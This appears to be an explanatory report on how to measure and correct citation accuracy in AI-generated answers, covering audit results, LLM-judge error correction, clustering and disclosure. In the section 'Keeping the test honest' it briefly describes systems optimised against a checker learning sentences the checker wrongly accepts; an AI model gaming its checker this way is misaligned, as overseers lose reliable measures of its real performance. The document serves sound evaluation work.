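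*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November system card for Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes an exercise in which teams of specialists used the model for biological research. According to the card, the model gave strong support for literature reviews, but the specialists noticed problems with its judgment, including a habit of "invoking literature with only shallow contextual relevance". Such a citation can pass tests for a working link, a relevant subject and even support for the claim, yet add nothing to the argument. The card does not report how often this happened.

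### How often do people misquote their sources?

Human writers make many of the same mistakes. The review of medical journals that Liu and colleagues cite found that about a quarter of citations misquote their source. A more recent review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), found that about 17% do, and that roughly half of the errors are serious.

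The failure rates of 23% to 61% for leading models in the Onweller study are higher than these figures, but the study also used a stricter test. People who check citations in journals normally read the cited paper and ask whether it supports the author's point, whereas the Onweller judge rejects any detail that it can't find in the copy of a web page. It might also reject many sound citations in published papers. The 15.9% of real citations that failed in *OpenBioRQ* is close to the human estimates, but the two figures come from different checkers and different kinds of text, so the similarity is only suggestive.

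To learn whether models cite more accurately than people, researchers would need to run the same checker on model-written and human-written texts about the same subjects, without revealing who wrote each one. The human error rate also isn't a natural target for models. A scientist who misquotes one paper in six has usually read some of the others closely and can answer questions about them, while a model can produce thousands of reports a day for readers who don't know the field.

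### Why the percentages can't be ranked together

The results differ partly because they count different things. The migraine answer alone could produce any of the following figures:

| What is counted | Result for the migraine answer |
|---|---|
| Citations that lead to a real source | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Relevant claims supported by the knowledge source | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Citations that support their own sentence | 1 of 5 (20%) |
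| Pairs of sentences and citations, under the Onweller rule for uncited sentences | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Answers without a significant fault | 0 of 1 (0%) |

The fourth figure is lower than the third because the remark about Greek has no citation, so the program would check it against the source cited in the next sentence.

Longer answers are more likely to contain an error, even if the share of incorrect claims stays the same. AIgazine reports that OpenAI found about 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. If 0.8% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 50 claims has about a 33% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33).

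The main audits also differ in their questions and in what counts as a failure.

| Audit | Questions | Counts as a failure | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Research questions | A cited page that contradicts a sentence, omits it or leaves the judge unsure | 23–61% of pairs, leading models |
| SourceCheckup | Medical questions | An answer that its sources don't fully support | 50–90% of answers |
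| Venkit and colleagues | Debate questions and others | A citation that doesn't support its statement | 20–60% of citations |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | PhD-level research tasks | A cited page that doesn't support the claim | 6–22% of citations |
| EBU | News and current affairs | A significant issue, as judged by a journalist | 45% of answers |
| Artificial Analysis | Factual questions, no search | A wrong answer rather than a refusal | About 12% of questions, best model |

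The best model's 12% on AA-Omniscience doesn't show that it is more reliable than a research agent that fails on 20% of its citations, because the 12% comes from difficult questions that a model answers from memory. The figure could be much lower for everyday questions or much higher for obscure ones. The checker's strictness matters just as much. When Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same citations, the share marked unsupported varied about sixfold.

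Finally, the citation audits don't cover the latest models. The newest models that Onweller and colleagues tested include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The large gains on AA-Omniscience suggest that the latest models recall facts more accurately, but they don't show whether the models cite the right sources for those facts.

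## How should an evaluation be designed so that its figures can be relied on?

Someone planning a new evaluation should decide what to count and what to call a failure before seeing any results.

Suppose a clinic is considering the system that wrote the migraine answer. The clinic plans to ask it 100 questions about medicines and expects about 20 claims in each answer, or about 2,000 in all.

### A working procedure

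1. Write down the decision that the results will inform, and how good the system must be.
2. Fix the standard of support, including what to do with partial support, uncited statements and pages that won't open.
3. Collect questions like the ones real users will ask.
4. Run the system and save each answer, its date and settings, and the full text of every source it cites.
5. Run the cheap checks: whether each reference exists, and whether its quotations and numbers appear in the source.
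6. Compare the claims with the saved sources.
7. Send doubtful and high-stakes claims to people, along with a random sample of the rest.
8. Correct the results for the checker's mistakes and calculate the margin of error.

Someone checking a single important report can skip the third step and usually the last, because the aim is to find errors rather than estimate how common they are.

The purpose of an evaluation comes first because it affects every later choice, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance also warns that automatic grading can shift an evaluation towards whatever software can easily score. The clinic could end up checking whether links work when its real concern is side effects.

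The clinic also has to decide whether to measure how the system did on these 100 questions or estimate how it would do on all the questions patients might ask. NIST's *New Report*, released in February 2026, explains that these are different quantities with different margins of error. Two models can differ clearly on a fixed set of questions even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference on all the questions patients might ask.

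Saving the sources matters because a page may disappear after the agent reads it, and a link test like the one Onweller and colleagues used would then fail a sound citation. The checker also needs the whole page. Goo and colleagues warn that reading only a fixed length from the start of a passage can make the unsupported rate look several times higher. They instead move a window along the full passage, so support counts wherever it appears.

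In the migraine answer, quick checks would find two of the four citation faults. A catalogue search would not find the 2023 review, and a number check would not find "2019" in source 2. But "1.8" does appear in source 1, so the false comparison with placebo would pass. If the answer had correctly given the difference as 0.7 days, the number check would have flagged it, because the source doesn't state that figure and the reader has to calculate it. Evaluators should therefore use quick checks to decide which claims to examine first, and judge the citations by reading more closely.

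### Which claims to check first

A research report can contain hundreds of claims, and Huang and colleagues note that a difficult claim can take hours to verify. Checking 200 claims would cost about $232 with their agent, or $42 with its cheaper version. Experts would cost far more, so an evaluator with a limited budget should favour important and risky claims, as Huang and colleagues did.

Checking every claim that a decision depends on, but only a sample of the rest, finds more serious errors but distorts the overall error rate unless the evaluator corrects for it. Suppose a report has 20 claims that a decision depends on and 180 others. A checker examines all 20 and finds four failures, then examines a random 30 of the others and finds three. The uncorrected failure rate is 7 out of 50, or 14%. Three failures in 30 suggest about 18 among the 180 other claims, so the corrected estimate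 is 22 out of 200, or 11%.

| Group | Claims in the report | Checked | Failed | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Other | 180 | 30 | 3 | 18 |
| All | 200 | 50 | 7 | 22 |

Seven of the 50 checked claims failed, which suggests a rate of 14%, but the estimated rate for the whole report is 11%, or 22 of 200 claims. Neither figure shows that one in five of the important claims failed.

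An average can hide a dangerous error even when someone has checked every claim. An answer with 39 correct claims and one dose that is ten times too high scores 97.5%. The clinic should list such errors individually, and could decide in advance that any wrong dose fails the whole answer.

### Claims, citations or answers?

A rate per claim is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new version makes fewer mistakes. A rate per citation describes what readers find when they follow the links, though a system can improve that rate by citing less. A patient who acts on a whole answer needs to know how often answers contain a serious failure.

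If 5% of claims fail independently, about 64% of answers with 20 claims contain at least one failure (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). But failures tend to cluster, because a model that misreads a source may get several claims wrong. If the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.2, about 32% of these answers contain a failure under the beta-binomial, a standard model of clustering. Since the same failure rate per claim can produce such different results, an evaluator should count the failed answers directly rather than calculate them from that rate.

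The method of averaging also affects the result, because pooling claims gives more weight to answers with more claims. If one answer has 1 failure among 10 claims and another has 45 among 90, pooling the claims gives a failure rate of 46%, while averaging the two answers' rates gives 30%.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the clinic's LLM judge flags 90% of unsupported claims but also 20% of supported ones. If 400 of the 2,000 claims are unsupported, the judge flags 360 of those and 320 of the 1,600 supported ones. The measured rate of unsupported claims is then 34% (680 of 2,000), when the true rate is 20%.

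Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse this calculation with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For unsupported claims, it becomes

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

which here gives (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20. The same judge would distort other rates by different amounts.

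| True unsupported rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 5% | 23.5% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 83% |

The raw figures also understate the differences between systems. A system with a true failure rate of 20% has four times as many failures as one with a rate of 5%, but the judge flags less than one and a half times as many.

The correction is only as accurate as its two error rates, which the clinic must estimate by having people label some claims. If the false-alarm rate were actually 25% rather than the estimated 20%, the corrected figure would fall from 20% to 14%. The closer the catch rate is to the false-alarm rate, the more the formula magnifies errors in these estimates.

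### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

If people label a random sample of the system's own claims, the clinic can use their verdicts directly and let the judge refine the estimate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares the correction formula with this approach, called PPI++ (from "prediction-powered inference"). Its estimate is

*H* + *λ* × (*A* − *S*)

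where *H* is the unsupported rate that people found in the sample, *S* is the judge's rate on the same sample, and *A* is the judge's rate on all the claims. The weight *λ* depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. It approaches 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one.

Suppose people find 22% of 200 random claims unsupported, and the judge flags 36% of the same 200 but 34% of all 2,000. The sample seems to contain a slightly higher share of unsupported claims than the full set, so the estimate should come down a little. For this judge, *λ* is about 0.5, which gives 22% + 0.5 × (34% − 36%) = 21%.

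The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for a true rate of 20%, calculated as if all claims were independent.

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| People label 200 random claims, no judge | ±5.5 points |
| Judge checks 2,000 claims, corrected with error rates from those 200 labels | ±8 points |
| PPI++ with the same labels and verdicts | ±4.6 points |

The correction formula does worse here than ignoring the judge, because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It is more useful when the labels come from another source, such as an older test with a different share of bad claims. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works in that case provided the judge's error rates stay the same, while other methods can become biased.

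Fiedler's experiments suggest that they often don't. In one, Mistral Large judged the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
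| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Applying the same error rates to every model made a wrong result more extreme. PPI++ put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead, and the interval it gave missed the true value. No formula can correct for a judge this weak. Citation checking has the same risk. A judge that spots wrong passages but misses subtle overstatements will favour a system whose faults are mostly overstatements. The clinic should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each system it compares.

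### Claims in one answer are not independent

The margins above are too narrow if claims in the same answer tend to succeed or fail together. The *design effect* shows by how much:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of claims checked per answer and *ρ* is the correlation between claims in the same answer. With 20 claims and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. Dividing 2,000 by 4.8 gives 417, so the clinic's claims carry about as much information as 417 independent ones.

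Spreading the same work over more answers helps a great deal.

| How the clinic picks 2,000 claims | Design effect | Equivalent independent claims | Margin at a 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from each of 100 answers | 4.8 | 417 | ±3.8 points |
| 5 from each of 400 answers | 1.8 | 1,111 | ±2.4 points |
| 1 from each of 2,000 answers | 1.0 | 2,000 | ±1.8 points |

With only 100 answers and this correlation, the equivalent number can never exceed 500, however many claims the clinic checks in each.

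To estimate the correlation, an evaluator compares the variation between answers (*B*) with the variation within them (*W*), both as mean squares from an analysis of variance:

*ρ* = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*m* − 1) × *W*)

An evaluation needs many answers to produce reliable figures. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), a study of mistakes by automatic answer checkers, found that estimates were unstable with fewer than 100 groups of answers.

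Real correlations can be at least as high as the one in the example. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individuals in their answers, the correlation among responses to the same prompt was 0.258. With 20 responses per prompt, that made 2,400 responses equivalent to only 407 independent ones. The study calculated some of its margins by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole prompts and measuring how much the result varied. Drawing single responses would have made those margins about a third too small. The clinic can use the same method by drawing whole answers. If it compares two systems, it should give both the same questions so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

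*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a formula from the social sciences that also allows for grouping. But *Position* (2025) warns that the usual error bars, including clustered ones, fail with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if none of 20 answers contains a serious error, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, although a system with a true failure rate of 14% would produce 20 such answers about one time in twenty. The paper recommends a Bayesian model that includes the grouping.

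Repeated verdicts from one judge are not independent either, and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to them. If ten verdicts on a claim have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, they give about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, so the money is better spent on more claims or a different judge.

### An example from medicine

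*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks its own answers against treatment guidelines. GPT-4o answers a question from retrieved passages, then splits the answer into atomic facts, typically seven. For each fact, the software retrieves seven new passages and the model labels the fact true or false. The model rewrites any facts labelled false and checks them again, up to three times, before it revises the full answer.

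Medically trained people assessed the results on 215 questions, including 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment.

| Questions | False facts caught | True facts accepted | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to develop the system (50) | 78% | 96% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer (60) | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
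| Tumour board (40) | 46% | 99% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology (65) | 52% | 100% | 7.7% | 3% |

The system caught far more false facts on the questions used to refine its instructions than on any other set. Different people assessed some of the sets, which may explain part of the gap, but a checker's score on the questions used to develop it is still a poor predictor of its score on new ones. If the clinic used a checker that caught 47% of false facts and raised no false alarms, it would have to roughly double the reported error rate to estimate the true one.

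The study's headline figure of 80% for detecting hallucinations needs similar care, as it comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the development questions. GPT-4o caught between 0% and 50% of hallucinated facts, depending on the question set. Only about 1% of its facts were hallucinated, so each of these percentages is based on only a few cases.

Checking and rewriting took about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as writing the first answer. A simpler method, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised GPT-4o's score on a separate medical test by 2.9 points, while fact-checking raised it by 1.1. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, fact-checking raised the score by 4.4 points and self-criticism by 0.8. With a large model, the case for fact-checking therefore depends more on the link from each fact to a guideline passage, which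 a doctor can open, than on the gain in score.

### Keeping the test honest

People get tired, and a provider may update a judge halfway through an evaluation. Hidden test claims, like those in the DeepFact study, can reveal both problems. They take little work to make, because the evaluator only has to confirm that an edit introduced an error, not research the whole claim. The clinic could change "12 weeks" to "16 weeks" in a correct sentence, and should include some unaltered sentences so that a checker who rejects everything also fails.

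Small sets of hidden claims give only a rough estimate of a checker's catch rate. If a checker catches 45 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be between 79% and 96%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so the catch rate measured on them shouldn't go into the correction formula without a check on real failures.

Test questions can leak into a model's training data, and a system with web search may find a published test while answering it. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces both risks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US programme that tests models on data they have not been exposed to, starting with models that handle both images and text. A clinic can write new questions for each round and repeat a few old ones to check whether the new set is harder.

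A checker's scores also become less informative once developers train a system to satisfy it. The system may learn to cite better, or it may learn the kinds of sentence that the checker wrongly accepts. In the ALCE experiment, even picking the best of four answers by automatic score raised that score about twice as much as it raised the human score. Goo and colleagues leave the problem of systems optimised against their checker to future work. Until someone solves it, the safest precaution is to keep a second checker and a set of human-labelled answers that the developers never see. If the training checker's scores rise while the others stay flat, the improvement is probably not real.

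### What to disclose

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting results from LLM judges, and Goo and colleagues argue that no one can compare two unsupported-citation rates unless the evaluators name the checker and procedure behind each. For an evaluation of cited answers, readers need to know:

- the system's version, settings and search access, and the dates of the test
- where the questions came from, and how many produced no usable answer
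- the unit counted, the standard of support, and the treatment of uncited statements and missing pages
- how much of each source the checker read
- the checker's version, instructions and pass threshold, with its catch and false-alarm rates on human-labelled claims from each system
- the raw and corrected rates, the number of human labels, and whether the margins allow for grouped claims
- every serious error in a high-stakes claim, listed individually
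- any change to the method after the first results, with the reason and its effect

Where copyright and privacy allow, the evaluator should also release the answers, saved sources and verdicts. Others can then rescore the same answers with a different checker or a stricter standard, which is the most direct way to find out how much a result depends on the method.
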